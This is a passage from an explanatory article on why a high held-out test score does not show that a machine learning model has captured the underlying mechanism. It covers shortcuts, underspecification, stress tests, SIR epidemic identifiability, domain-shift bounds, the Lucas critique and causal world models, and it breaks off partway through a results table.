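# Accuracy and credibility in machine learning: why a good test score does not show that a model has learned the mechanism

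## What a standard test measures and what credibility adds

Machine learning is a way of building a computer program from examples, without writing its rules by hand. The resulting program, called a model, takes an input such as today's weather and returns a prediction such as tomorrow's temperature. Researchers usually judge a model by its accuracy, or how well its predictions match the outcomes in a given set of data, by whatever score they choose. Credibility means the grounds for trusting the model in the conditions where people will use it, including conditions its standard test did not cover.

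A model can be accurate without being credible because it can predict well without capturing the mechanism, the process that produces the outcomes. In an epidemic, the mechanism is infection. Sick people infect healthy ones, and the outbreak slows when too few healthy people remain. This process keeps operating when surface patterns in the data change, so a model that has learned only the patterns of the first few weeks may forecast well for a while and then go badly wrong. The problem is especially difficult in forecasting because nobody has data yet for the period being forecast.

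### Training and the held-out test

Suppose a power company wants to predict each day's electricity demand in a city. It has ten years of daily records, each pairing inputs (temperature, hours of daylight, day of the week) with that day's demand. The model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, ranging from a handful in a simple model to billions in a large neural network. Training starts from more or less arbitrary parameter values. The training program runs the formula on the records, measures how far the predictions are from the actual demand, and slightly adjusts each parameter in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this many times, usually until the error stops falling.

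A model's error on its training data is a poor guide to its error on new data, because the program chose the parameters to make the training error small. The average over a large sample is normally close to the true average. *Testing for Overfitting* (2023) explains why the usual guarantee of this fails when the sample is the training data.

In a held-out test, developers set some records aside, train the model on the rest, freeze it, and then score it on the records they set aside. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, says that machine learning "turns on one simple trick": split the data, allow anything on the training part, and rank the models on the test part.

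Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out what the score measures. Write $f$ for the model, $x_i$ and $y_i$ for the inputs and the outcome of the $i$-th held-out record, $n$ for the number of such records, and $\ell$ for the penalty for a miss. The score is the empirical error, the average penalty over the held-out records:

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big)$$

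What the developers want to know is the expected error, the average penalty over everything that the same source could ever produce:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(X), Y)\big]$$

The score is a valid estimate of the expected error if there are enough held-out records and they are separate random draws from a single unchanging source. The records must also be independent of the model, so they can't be used in training. The estimate can then be very precise. For example, if a model labels 90% of 10,000 held-out images correctly, its true accuracy is within about 0.6 percentage points of 90%, with 95% confidence.

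A good held-out score therefore guarantees only good average performance on further data from the same source. A demand model with an average error of 2% over a year can still miss by 15% on the ten hottest days if its error is about 1.6% on the others. And if half the city installs air conditioning next spring, the guarantee no longer applies, because the new records don't come from the old source. Such a difference between the training data and the data a model is later used on is called a distribution shift.

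Weather data doesn't meet the "separate random draws" condition, because one day's weather resembles the next. A random split could put the Tuesday of a heatwave in the training data and the Wednesday in the test. WeatherBench, the main public test for weather models, splits its data by time instead, and by default scores models on the most recent year.

Even a small shift in the data can lower a model's score. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe a 2019 study in which Recht and colleagues rebuilt ImageNet, a famous collection of labelled photographs, by copying the original collection method as closely as they could. Models did about 11–14% worse on the new photographs, but their ranking barely changed.

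A high score on a test labelled "reasoning" may not be evidence about reasoning in particular. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared model rankings across 56 public tests, many of them labelled with an ability such as "reasoning" or "knowledge". Rankings agreed as strongly between tests with different labels as between tests that shared a label.

### What makes a predictor credible

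D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a predictor credible if people can trust it in practice. They argue that in many applications a credible model must predict well on familiar data and also encode "some essential structure of the underlying system". Which structure it needs depends on the task. A model for medical diagnosis needs the causal relationships that stay the same when doctors intervene. A program that answers questions needs facts about the world, but in a translation program those facts may interfere with the meaning of the sentence.

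Under this definition, a credible model needs only the structure that its application requires, which may be a small part of the mechanism. For example, a model used only to forecast demand for the next hour may need very little structure.

The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft guidance from the US drug regulator, defines credibility as trust in a model's performance for a particular context of use, built up by collecting evidence. Credibility in this sense depends on what people have shown about a model, while D'Amour and colleagues focus on its internal structure. In practice, both approaches usually rely on evidence from the model's behaviour, because nobody can easily read the structure of a network with billions of parameters.

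Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) make a similar distinction in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, using the example of a doctor. A patient may trust a doctor who cites respectable studies for each decision, or one with a long record of correct diagnoses. They point out that the second kind of trust is really trust in the evaluation. If the record comes entirely from easy cases, it gives the patient little reason to trust the doctor with a hard one.

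### Three students and three exams

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) illustrate the difference with two history students in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. Alice has spent weeks trying to understand Hannibal's campaigns, while Bob memorized the book the night before the exam. Bob is likely to get the better grade on a multiple-choice exam that asks how many elephants Hannibal had.

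The comparison is closer to machine learning with a third student, and with arithmetic instead of history. Suppose three students use past papers to prepare for an exam on word problems. Mia memorises the answers. Pat notices that problems in these papers containing the word "altogether" always require addition, and those containing "left" always require subtraction. Uma understands what addition and subtraction do.

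If the school's ordinary exam recycles questions from the pile, all three get full marks. Mia fails a fresh paper in the same style with new numbers, while Pat and Uma still get full marks. Then the school sets a paper of altered problems, such as "Tom gave away 3 apples and has 5 left. How many did he have at the start?" Pat sees "left", subtracts, and answers 2, while Uma gives the correct answer, 8.

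| | Recycled questions | Fresh paper, same style | Altered problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia (memorised answers) | passes | fails | fails |
| Pat (learned patterns) | passes | passes | fails |
| Uma (understands) | passes | passes | passes |

The recycled exam corresponds to scoring a model on its own training data, and the fresh paper to the held-out test. The altered paper is a stress test, an evaluation designed to check one specific behaviour that the held-out test does not check. A longer fresh paper, or twenty fresh papers, would not help the school distinguish Pat from Uma, because the two will get the same mark on any paper in the same style.

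A test on altered data also has to be fair, and Geirhos and colleagues ask that it have a well-defined right answer. White noise is certainly a shift for a model trained on photographs, but it has no correct label, so the result would mean very little.

The comparison is misleading in one respect because it sorts the pupils into clean types, while real understanding comes in parts. Uma may understand the apple problems but not fractions. Pat's rule is also partly right, since "left" often signals subtraction, both in exams and outside them. Similarly, an epidemic model may get the early growth right but the effect of immunity wrong. So failing one stress test reveals a fault but doesn't show that the model has captured nothing of the mechanism. Passing one rules out only reliance on the patterns that test broke. Freiesleben and Zezulka also treat a score's support for a wider claim as a matter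 of degree that can change with new evidence.

Geirhos and colleagues suggest, as a default, not crediting a model with a high-level ability when a simple pattern would explain the result. But they are clear that neural networks can acquire such abilities. A simple pattern is just the most convenient route, as Geirhos told Cyber Valley in *Sometimes too convenient*, and a network trained on more demanding material can learn complex relationships.

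### Overfitting, shortcuts and underspecification

Mia's fault is overfitting, which means that the model fits the accidents of its training examples and so does badly on new ones. For example, a curve with ten adjustable numbers, fitted to ten days of demand figures, can pass through every point exactly, including the day when a factory happened to shut, and may give an absurd answer for day eleven. The held-out test is meant to detect this, and it usually does. It works less well when a team tries a thousand models on the same held-out records and reports the best one, because part of that model's score is then luck.

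Pat's fault is a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but is not part of the mechanism. To demonstrate this, Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules would solve this task: go by shape, count the white pixels (moons are smaller), or go by position. The network did very well on held-out pictures, but these had the same layout as the training pictures, so they could not show which rule it was using. When the researchers moved the shapes around, the network did no better than random guessing, so it had been going by position.

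Researchers often call such patterns spurious correlations. In *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) say the name fits because these patterns tend to change when real-world data shift. Models do not always rely on them. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) reports that sound-recognition models came to rely on four of the five false cues planted in their training data.

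Underspecification is a fault in how the school selects pupils, rather than in any one pupil. A school that admits pupils on the fresh paper alone cannot choose between Pat and Uma, so it gets one or the other by luck. In machine learning, a training procedure is underspecified when it can return many models that score equally on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere, much as one equation with two unknowns has many solutions.

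In the power company's records, temperature and hours of daylight might rise and fall together so closely that either one predicts demand. If the company trains the same model twice from different random starting values, one run may rely on temperature and the other on daylight, yet their held-out scores may match. In an October heatwave, when the days are short but air conditioners are running, only the model that relies on temperature would forecast the surge in demand.

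The daylight model in this example has also taken a shortcut, which is why people confuse shortcuts with underspecification. A shortcut is a property of one model, while underspecification is a property of the procedure that produced it, which might have produced a sound model on another run.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a case in which a shortcut improves the held-out score. In their example, doctors had drawn ink around the suspicious spots in a set of skin photographs. The best-scoring model has to use the ink, and every retraining run will show the same defect, so the developers need different data. An underspecified procedure instead produces models that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently from run to run, so extra tests or constraints can pick out a better one. D'Amour and colleagues suggest that this need not reduce held-out accuracy.

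### Contracts and three kinds of stress test

A stress test needs a stated behaviour to check. D'Amour and colleagues call this a contract, a term they take from Jacovi and colleagues, who argue that trust in a model is always trust in some explicit or implicit commitment about how it will behave in a given context. The contract need not concern overall accuracy. A credit-scoring model might be right only half the time, but if its users learn that it is usually right for one group of applicants and usually wrong for another, they can trust it for the first group even though its overall accuracy has not changed.

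The held-out test checks only one contract, which concerns the model's average performance on data from the same source as its training data. D'Amour and colleagues describe three types of stress test that check other contracts. A bad enough result on any of these tests shows that the model does not meet the contract being checked.

**Scores by subgroup.** The tester divides the ordinary held-out data by some feature and scores each part separately. For the power company, the contract might be that forecasts are as good for the old town as for the suburbs. This method often needs no new data, and it can reveal failures that the overall score hides. A model that is right on 95% of 900 common cases and 55% of 100 rare ones still scores 91% overall. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) describes this as a regular effect of shortcuts, which can leave the average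 high while some groups get unacceptably poor results. However, somebody has to think of the right feature to divide by, and small groups give noisy scores.

**Scoring a model on shifted data** means testing it on data that differ from the training data in a known way. The tester can alter the inputs, as ImageNet-C does by applying 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, to ordinary test photographs. The tester can also collect data differently, perhaps with a new instrument. The power company could train on its cooler years and test on its hottest one. The score is still an average, so it can reveal a problem without identifying it.

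In a test on **matched pairs of inputs**, the tester changes one thing about an input and compares the predictions before and after. Some changes, such as renaming the weather station, should not affect the demand forecast. Others, such as raising the temperature on a July afternoon from 30 to 35 degrees, should move it in a known direction. A test on matched pairs would expose the daylight model before October. The altered input has to be realistic, because the company would learn very little about any day it will face from testing a July afternoon with January daylight.

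Passing a stress test is weaker evidence than failing one. According to Jacovi and colleagues, any evaluation on data rests on the assumptions that the data represent the process they came from, that this process will not drift much, and that the metric captures the contract. The metric can fail to capture the contract even when the data are perfect. For example, "treat groups fairly" has several mathematical versions, and no model can satisfy all of them at once. In its draft, the FDA asks developers to explain how their test data apply to the intended use, and to keep monitoring a model that stays in service, since its performance can change over time.

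Writing a contract also requires knowledge of the field that a held-out test does not. Anyone can set aside a random tenth of the records, but someone at the power company has to anticipate an October heatwave for the contract to cover it.

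## Theory: why one set of data can fit many mechanisms

The power company's temperature model and daylight model get the same score because their forecasts agree on almost every day in the company's records. D'Amour and colleagues define this situation in terms that apply to any training procedure.

### A set of equally good predictors

Suppose a training procedure chooses a predictor $f$ from a collection $\mathcal{F}$, such as all the networks with a given layout, using data from a source with distribution $P$. Write $R_P(f)$ for the predictor's expected error on further data from that source, the quantity that a held-out score estimates. Now collect all the predictors whose expected error is within a small tolerance $\epsilon$ of the best available:

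$$\mathcal{F}^* = \Big\{ f \in \mathcal{F} : R_P(f) \le \min_{g \in \mathcal{F}} R_P(g) + \epsilon \Big\}$$

The procedure is underspecified if it could return many different members of $\mathcal{F}^*$. A larger held-out test can detect smaller differences in error, which amounts to shrinking $\epsilon$. But if two predictors differ only on inputs that the source never produces, their errors are exactly equal, and no test on data from that source can tell them apart.

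Much of this variety is harmless. For example, swapping two units inside a neural network, along with all their connections, changes the parameters but none of the predictions. The variety becomes harmful when members of $\mathcal{F}^*$ make different predictions on inputs that are rare in training and common later, such as hot days in October. Researchers in causal inference say that such data lack positivity, meaning that some relevant combination of inputs had no chance of appearing.

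By contrast, in a structural conflict such as the one in the skin photographs with ink marks, the credible predictor is not in $\mathcal{F}^*$, because a predictor that uses the shortcut has a lower error. The doctors who drew the marks may have known things about the patient that the photograph does not show, in which case the marks carry information about the diagnosis.

### Two diseases with the same early counts

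D'Amour and colleagues demonstrate underspecification with the SIR model, a standard model of epidemics. It divides a population of $N$ people into $S$ who are susceptible, $I$ who are infectious and $R$ who have recovered, and describes how these numbers change over time:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\beta \frac{I}{N} S, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \beta \frac{I}{N} S - \frac{I}{D}, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = \frac{I}{D}$$

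The transmission rate $\beta$ is the number of people an infectious person would infect each day if everyone else were susceptible. $D$ is the average number of days a person stays infectious. The researchers generated their data from these same equations, so the model started with the right form of mechanism, and training only had to find $\beta$ and $D$ from the number of infections up to a certain day.

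Early in an epidemic nearly everyone is susceptible, so $S/N$ is close to 1 and the middle equation simplifies to

$$\frac{dI}{dt} \approx \left(\beta - \frac{1}{D}\right) I, \qquad \text{so} \qquad I(t) \approx I(0)\, e^{(\beta - 1/D)t}$$

The early counts therefore determine only the growth rate $\beta - 1/D$, but the model has two unknowns, $\beta$ and $D$. Any pair of values with that growth rate fits the counts.

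A disease with $\beta = 0.2$ and $D = 10$ days and one with $\beta = 0.6$ and $D = 2$ days both grow at a rate of 0.1 a day, so cases double about once a week. If ten people in a city of a million are infectious on day 0, about 200 will be infectious on day 30 with either disease, and the exact counts will differ by about one person.

The later course of an epidemic depends on the basic reproduction number $R_0 = \beta D$, the average number of people that one case infects at the start. It is 2 for the ten-day disease and 1.2 for the two-day disease. To find the peak, write $s = S/N$ and $i = I/N$ for the susceptible and infectious shares of the population, and divide the equation for $i$ by the equation for $s$:

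$$\frac{di}{ds} = -1 + \frac{1}{R_0 s}$$

Starting from $s \approx 1$ and $i \approx 0$, this gives $i = 1 - s + (\ln s)/R_0$. Infections stop rising when each case infects exactly one other person, which happens at $s = 1/R_0$. Substituting this value gives the peak:

$$i_{\text{peak}} = 1 - \frac{1 + \ln R_0}{R_0}$$

At the peak, about 15% of the population is infectious with the ten-day disease and about 1.5% with the two-day disease. A hospital planner with a month of nearly perfect data could not tell which outbreak to prepare for.

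The two diseases also respond differently to the same policy. Suppose that early in the outbreak the government halves $\beta$ by restricting contact. The growth rate of the ten-day disease falls to $0.1 - 0.1 = 0$, so the number of cases stays constant. The growth rate of the two-day disease falls to $0.3 - 0.5 = -0.2$, so its cases halve about every three and a half days.

| | Ten-day disease | Two-day disease |
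|---|---|---|
| Transmission rate $\beta$ | 0.2 per day | 0.6 per day |
| Infectious period $D$ | 10 days | 2 days |
| Early growth rate | 0.1 per day | 0.1 per day |
| Reproduction number $R_0$ | 2 | 1.2 |
| Share infectious at the peak | about 15% | about 1.5% |
| Growth rate after halving $\beta$ | 0 | −0.2 per day |

The change in the growth rate after the policy also supplies the missing information. Halving $\beta$ lowers the growth rate by $\beta/2$, so doubling the observed drop gives $\beta$, which is 0.2 in one case and 0.6 in the other. This works only if the government knows that the policy halved transmission.

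Without such information, the result of training depends on where training starts. The pairs of $\beta$ and $D$ that fit equally well form a curve, $\beta = 0.1 + 1/D$ in this example, and training stops when it reaches a point on the curve. D'Amour and colleagues varied only the starting value of $D$ and got a wide range of forecasts, including two that fitted the observed data identically but predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart. They note that epidemiologists who advise governments narrow the choice with outside evidence. Studies of how long patients carry the virus constrain $D$, and surveys of how often people meet constrain $\beta$.

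The early growth is only approximately exponential, and with perfect, noise-free counts the slight departure from exponential growth would in principle identify both parameters. But in the city of a million, that departure is the one person in 200 on day 30, and real counts are never accurate enough to detect it.

To measure the effect of noise, Melikechi, Young and colleagues (2021) simulated an epidemic in *Limits of epidemic prediction using SIR models*, with a true $R_0$ of 3 in a city of ten million. They added random noise to the daily counts and fitted the model, repeating this 1,000 times. The estimates of $R_0$ ranged from 1.88 to 5.01, even though the data ran until more than half the population had been infected. The estimates of $\beta$ and $1/D$ rose and fell together, so their difference, the growth rate, stayed reliable. They also examined the same epidemic at day 60, halfway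 to its peak, assuming that doctors detect every infection and that the counts are off by about 20%. The best possible statistical test would then have a 50% chance of failing to distinguish two pairs of parameters whose forecasts of total infections differ by 5% to 10% of the whole population.

Melikechi and colleagues also fitted the model to New York City's reported COVID-19 cases from the first two weeks of March 2020. When they assumed that the city was detecting 5% of infections, the best fit had an $R_0$ of 1.14 and an infectious period of under six hours. That infectious period is implausibly short, but the fit to the case counts showed no sign of a problem. The error may be partly due to the city expanding its testing during those weeks, which the fitted model ignored.

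How much this matters depends on the question. *Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time* (2023) reports that data often give poor estimates of $R_0$ and the final size of an outbreak. They give much better estimates of the initial growth rate and the height and timing of the peak, at least by the time the peak arrives, but a forecast of the peak has lost most of its value by then.

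Reported margins of error can also mislead. *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models* (2026) found that the confidence interval around an estimate from a short stretch of noisy data can be narrow and still miss the true value.

A different kind of data can help more than a longer series of the same kind. *Parameter estimation in the SIR model from early infections* (2020) argues that there is "no hope" of recovering both parameters from total counts over a very short early period. It proposes instead using the times when individual people in a contact network caught the disease.

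### Equal test error in a simple neural network

The SIR model has two adjustable numbers. Neural networks usually have more parameters than training examples, so a great many parameter settings can fit the examples perfectly. D'Amour and colleagues worked out the consequences for a network simple enough to analyse exactly, called a random feature model:

$$f_W(x) = \theta \cdot \sigma(Wx)$$

The input $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers. The matrix $W$ contains random numbers that training never changes, and it turns the input into $N$ new numbers, or features. The function $\sigma$ transforms each feature nonlinearly, for instance by replacing negative values with zero. Training adjusts only $\theta$, the list of weights that combine the features into a prediction. The true answer is a weighted sum of the inputs, $a \cdot x$.

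When there are more features than training examples, infinitely many choices of $\theta$ reproduce every training answer exactly. Gradient descent, the usual training method, finds the smallest of them if it starts from zero. With the data fixed, the only arbitrary part left is the random draw of $W$.

In the limit of very large networks and datasets, any two draws of $W$ give networks with the same test error. But the two networks do not make the same mistakes. If $e_1$ and $e_2$ are their errors on the same input, then

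$$\mathbb{E}\big[(e_1 - e_2)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[e_1^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[e_2^2\big] - 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[e_1 e_2\big]$$

Over a wide range of network sizes, the left-hand side is close to twice the mean squared error of a single network. The final term must therefore be close to zero, so the two networks' errors are nearly unrelated.

To show that this can matter, the researchers added the same vector $x_0$, tiny compared with the inputs, to every test input. They chose $x_0$ to push one network's predictions as far off as possible, subject to $a \cdot x_0 = 0$ so that the right answers did not change. This roughly tripled the targeted network's mean squared error but barely affected networks with a different random $W$. The direction in which each network is vulnerable depends on its $W$, which is drawn at random before training.

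The result concerns a shift designed by someone who knows the network's weights. The theory gives no estimate of how often other shifts in the inputs, such as those caused by a hotter summer or a new measuring instrument, would be damaging. It also assumes that the true relationship between inputs and outputs is very simple and that the network has only one trained layer. D'Amour and colleagues tested full-size networks separately by retraining them with different random starting values.

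### A bound on the error after a shift

If developers know something about the conditions a model will meet, they might hope to calculate the worst error it could make there. The best-known result of this kind comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It covers models that answer yes or no, such as a spam filter trained on email from many existing users (the source, $S$) and then given to a new user (the target, $T$). Write $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ for the error rates of a model $h$ on the source and the target. With probability at least $1-\eta$, every model $h$ in the chosen class satisfies

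$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\hat{d}(S,T) + 4\sqrt{\frac{2v\log(2m) + \log(2/\eta)}{m}} + \lambda$$

The source error $\varepsilon_S(h)$ is the familiar quantity that a held-out test estimates.

The divergence $\hat{d}(S,T)$ measures how different the two sets of inputs are relative to this class of models. Any two models in the class disagree on some fraction of the source emails and some fraction of the target emails. The divergence is twice the largest gap between those two fractions, over all possible pairs of models. Calculating it requires emails from both users but no labels.

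The square-root term accounts for developers having only samples of email rather than the full distributions. In it, $m$ is the number of unlabelled examples from each distribution, and $v$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class of models is.

Finally, $\lambda$ is the sum of the source and target errors of $h^*$, the single model that makes this sum smallest. If the new user regards newsletters as spam and the existing users want them, no filter can suit everyone, so $\lambda$ is large.

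This proof of the bound ignores sampling error. When $h$ is wrong about a target email, either $h^*$ is wrong too or the two models disagree. So the target error of $h$ is at most the target error of $h^*$ plus the rate at which they disagree on the target. By the definition of the divergence, this rate is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}d$ higher than their disagreement rate on the source. They can disagree on a source email only if one of them is wrong about it, which happens at most $\varepsilon_S(h) + \varepsilon_S(h^*)$ of the time. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

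Underspecification makes the bound very loose. Suppose two filters in the class agree on every source email but disagree on 40% of the new user's. Half the divergence is then at least 0.4, so the bound is at least 40% for every filter in the class, even one that makes no mistakes for the new user, because the bound has to hold for any filter that training might have returned.

The bound is also hard to calculate in practice. Estimating $\lambda$ requires labelled target data, and Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough of it would not need to adapt a source model. Calculating the divergence exactly is computationally intractable even for simple linear classifiers. They instead estimate it by training a classifier to tell source examples from target examples, but this gives an underestimate, and a valid guarantee needs an overestimate.

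The sampling term can exceed 1, the highest possible error rate. Their experiment used Amazon product reviews, with 5,000 to 6,000 unlabelled reviews for each type of product and a VC dimension of 1,601. With those figures, the square-root term is about 9. Reducing it to 0.05 would take roughly 400 million reviews for each type of product.

Ben-David and colleagues did not intend the experiment to produce a numerical guarantee, and they left that term out. Even without it, when they tested models on clothing reviews, the estimated divergence from book or DVD reviews was well above one half, so the bound on the error rate was no better than guessing. But models trained on more distant product types did make more errors on clothing. A developer can therefore use the divergence to judge which of several shifts is likely to be worse, even when the bound is too loose to predict the error rate.

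Newer bounds for narrower settings do somewhat better. *Generalization Analysis and Method for Domain Generalization* (2026) tested one on a network that forecasts energy use. The actual increase in error never exceeded the bound, which was fairly tight for one type of shift and looser for two others. *ODD* (2025) estimates a classifier's error from unlabelled target examples, accepting a chosen probability of being wrong. Its estimates stayed within that failure rate in most settings but exceeded it in a few. Methods like this need inputs from the target conditions, which a forecaster of the next decade does not have.

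### The Lucas critique

In the SIR example, a policy changed $\beta$ by a known amount and left $D$ unchanged. Economic policy is harder to model because people change their behaviour in response to it. The economist Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that this undermines the use of statistical forecasting models to compare policies, however well they forecast.

The models he had in mind predict the next state of the economy from the current state $y_t$, the policy $x_t$, random shocks $e_t$ and a list of fitted parameters $\theta$:

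$$y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta, e_t)$$

To evaluate a policy, economists would put a new sequence of values for $x$ into the formula and keep $\theta$ fixed. But $\theta$ summarises the decisions of households and firms, such as how much to save or invest. Those decisions depend on people's expectations, which depend on how the government usually behaves, so $\theta$ changes when the government adopts a new rule.

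The Phillips curve, the historical tendency of unemployment to be low when inflation is high, was the most contentious example. In the simple model that Lucas used, each producer sees the price of its own product and cannot immediately tell whether a rise reflects stronger demand for that product or general inflation. Unexpected inflation therefore leads producers to make more than usual, and expected inflation has no such effect:

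$$\text{output above normal} = a \times (\text{inflation} - \text{expected inflation})$$

Suppose that $a = 0.5$ and that inflation has averaged 2% for decades, so everyone expects 2%. In a year with 4% inflation, output is 1% above normal. A statistician who fits a line to these decades will find that output rises above normal by half a percentage point for each percentage point of inflation above 2%. The line will do well on held-out years from the same period. It seems to imply that the government can keep output 1% above normal permanently by keeping inflation at 4%. If the government tries this, people come to expect 4% inflation, and output returns to normal.

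The claims "higher inflation raises output" and "unexpected inflation raises output" fit the old data equally well, because expected inflation never changed. The slope $a$ also depends on policy. If policy makes inflation more erratic, producers will attribute more of any price rise to general inflation and respond less to the rise, so $a$ falls.

Lucas also tried to estimate how large the errors could be, using tax credits for business investment. Economists had forecast the effect of a credit by assuming that firms would treat it as permanent. But governments often use such credits temporarily so that firms will bring their investment forward. In a simple model, Lucas calculated that a credit that comes and goes frequently would have about seven times the effect of a permanent one when switched on. For a credit that is typically absent for five years and then available for one year, the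 ratio was about 4.5. He expected this ratio to be somewhat smaller if firms take longer than a year to adjust.

Lucas thought the models' record in short-term forecasting was good and likely to improve. Forecasters were already compensating for drifting parameters by refitting their equations often, giving little weight to old data and correcting new forecasts by the size of recent errors. These adjustments keep next quarter's forecast close to the truth whether or not the equations describe the economy correctly. He therefore argued that the features behind success in short-term forecasting "are unrelated to quantitative policy evaluation".

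Lucas showed that fitted relations can shift under a new policy, but economists have to measure the size of the shift in each case. Keynesian economists later disputed how much his argument explained about the 1970s, when inflation and unemployment rose together. Lucas thought economists could still predict the response to a clearly announced change of rule, if they modelled how people form expectations and estimated how behaviour varies with the rule. He saw no prospect of forecasting the response to a series of unannounced, improvised decisions.

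The power company would have this problem if it started charging more for electricity in the evening. Its records from years of flat prices cannot show how many customers would run their washing machines at noon instead.

### What success under many interventions implies

The epidemic and Phillips curve examples suggest that data from a changed system can distinguish mechanisms that ordinary data cannot. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a related general result in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. Roughly, any agent that makes good decisions under a wide enough range of interventions must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment, whatever its design or training. An ordinary predictor counts as an agent here, and its decisions are its predictions.

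A causal model here consists of a graph and a set of tables. The graph has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. Each variable has a table that gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of its direct causes' values. Together, the graph and tables determine how likely each outcome is after an intervention, a change that someone imposes on the system from outside.

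Observational data alone usually can't establish which variable causes which. Suppose infection and fever often occur together in a hospital's records. A model in which infection causes fever and one in which fever causes infection can reproduce the same table of how often each combination occurs. But if a nurse lowers the patients' temperature with ice packs, the first model predicts that the infections will remain, while the second predicts that some will go away. A model that uses temperature to predict infection needs to have the causal direction right to work in a ward where every patient has ice packs.

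The theorem concerns what the authors call local interventions. A local intervention changes one variable by a rule that ignores all the others, for example by fixing its value, adding a constant to it or reversing it. The agent must also cope with mixtures, in which one of several interventions happens with known probabilities. Write $\sigma$ for such an intervention or mixture, $U$ for the score the agent tries to maximise, $\pi_\sigma$ for its way of making decisions under $\sigma$, and $\pi^*_\sigma$ for the best possible way. The agent has regret of at most $\delta$ if

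$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi_\sigma}[U] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*_\sigma}[U] - \delta \qquad \text{for every } \sigma$$

If this holds, someone who sees only the agent's decisions under each $\sigma$ can reconstruct an approximate causal model. Every probability in the model's tables is within $\gamma(\delta)$ of the true one, where $\gamma(0) = 0$ and $\gamma$ grows in proportion to $\delta$ when $\delta$ is small. A perfect agent's decisions are therefore enough to recover the exact causal model of all the variables that affect the score directly or indirectly. With an imperfect agent, the reconstruction may miss some weak causal links.

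The proof uses only the agent's decisions, and looks at the points where they change. Suppose a doctor should treat a patient whenever the chance of disease exceeds 20%, and we want to know how likely the disease is in people exposed to some chemical. We give the doctor a series of imaginary patients. With probability $q$ the patient has been exposed, and otherwise an intervention has ensured that the patient does not have the disease. The overall chance of disease is therefore $q$ times the unknown probability. If a perfect doctor starts treating at $q = 0.5$, the unknown probability must be $0.2/0.5 = 40\%$. Repeating this with other mixtures fills in the rest of the tables and the arrows between variables, including variables that the doctor never observes directly.

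Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find low-regret decisions under these interventions. In simulations of 1,000 small random environments, they recovered causal models from agents' decisions and examined how the errors in those models changed as they allowed the agents more regret.

The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- **The agent's decision does not affect the environment it is trying to predict.** Weather forecasting fits this well. An epidemic forecast that persuades people to stay at home does not, and neither does a robot moving objects around. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend to such cases, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper on them, entitled *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*.
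- **The best decision depends on the state of the environment.** If one decision were always best, an agent could make it every time and know nothing.
- **The agent performs well under all mixtures of local interventions**, on every relevant variable, including those it cannot observe. This is by far the most demanding condition.
- **The agent knows which intervention has taken place.** This makes the agent's task easier, so the conclusion also applies to an agent that does equally well without being told.
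- **The environment is not one of a few finely balanced exceptions.** For example, a variable might affect only how much an outcome varies and leave its average untouched, in which case it may have no influence on the best decision. Such exceptions require very precise coincidences in the probabilities.

The theorem does not imply that training will produce a causal model. If the training data fit infection causing fever and fever causing infection equally well, no procedure can learn from those data which is true without further assumptions, and the theorem then implies that no agent trained on them can be reliably robust. A high held-out score is not evidence that the theorem's condition holds, because that score involves no interventions.

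The theorem shows that an outsider could extract a causal model by querying the agent about enough situations, but it does not show how the network represents that information internally. The agent might store it in a form that nobody would recognise as a graph with tables. The theorem also does not cover changes that are not naturally interventions on existing variables, such as the arrival of a new variable or a change in which cases get into the data.

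The theorem is hard to apply in practice mainly because it requires robustness to more interventions than anyone can test. A demand model that passes tests with altered temperatures, holidays and prices has met only a small part of this requirement. Richens and Everitt expect agents that are robust to a smaller set of shifts to have learned some of the causal model, but they leave open how much of it could be recovered from those agents.

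## Retraining and comparison studies: equal test scores, unequal behaviour

Theory shows that equally accurate models can behave differently after a shift, but not how often training on real data produces such models. Researchers can investigate this by training the same model many times with different random seeds and comparing the results. The seed is a number that fixes the random choices in each run, such as the starting values of the parameters and the order of the examples. Developers choose seeds arbitrarily, so if a model's behaviour on new data changes with the seed, the training data and the held-out test did not determine that behaviour.

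### One training procedure, many runs

D'Amour and colleagues took systems for images, text and medical records and retrained each one several times, usually changing only the seed. They checked that the held-out scores were nearly equal, then gave every version the same stress tests. They looked for a large spread in stress-test scores that the held-out scores did not predict and that reflected consistent differences between the models rather than chance.

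For example, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on ImageNet. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on the held-out photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. They then tested the copies on the most heavily corrupted versions of the same photographs and on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of everyday objects in varied settings.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between runs (points) |
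|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 |
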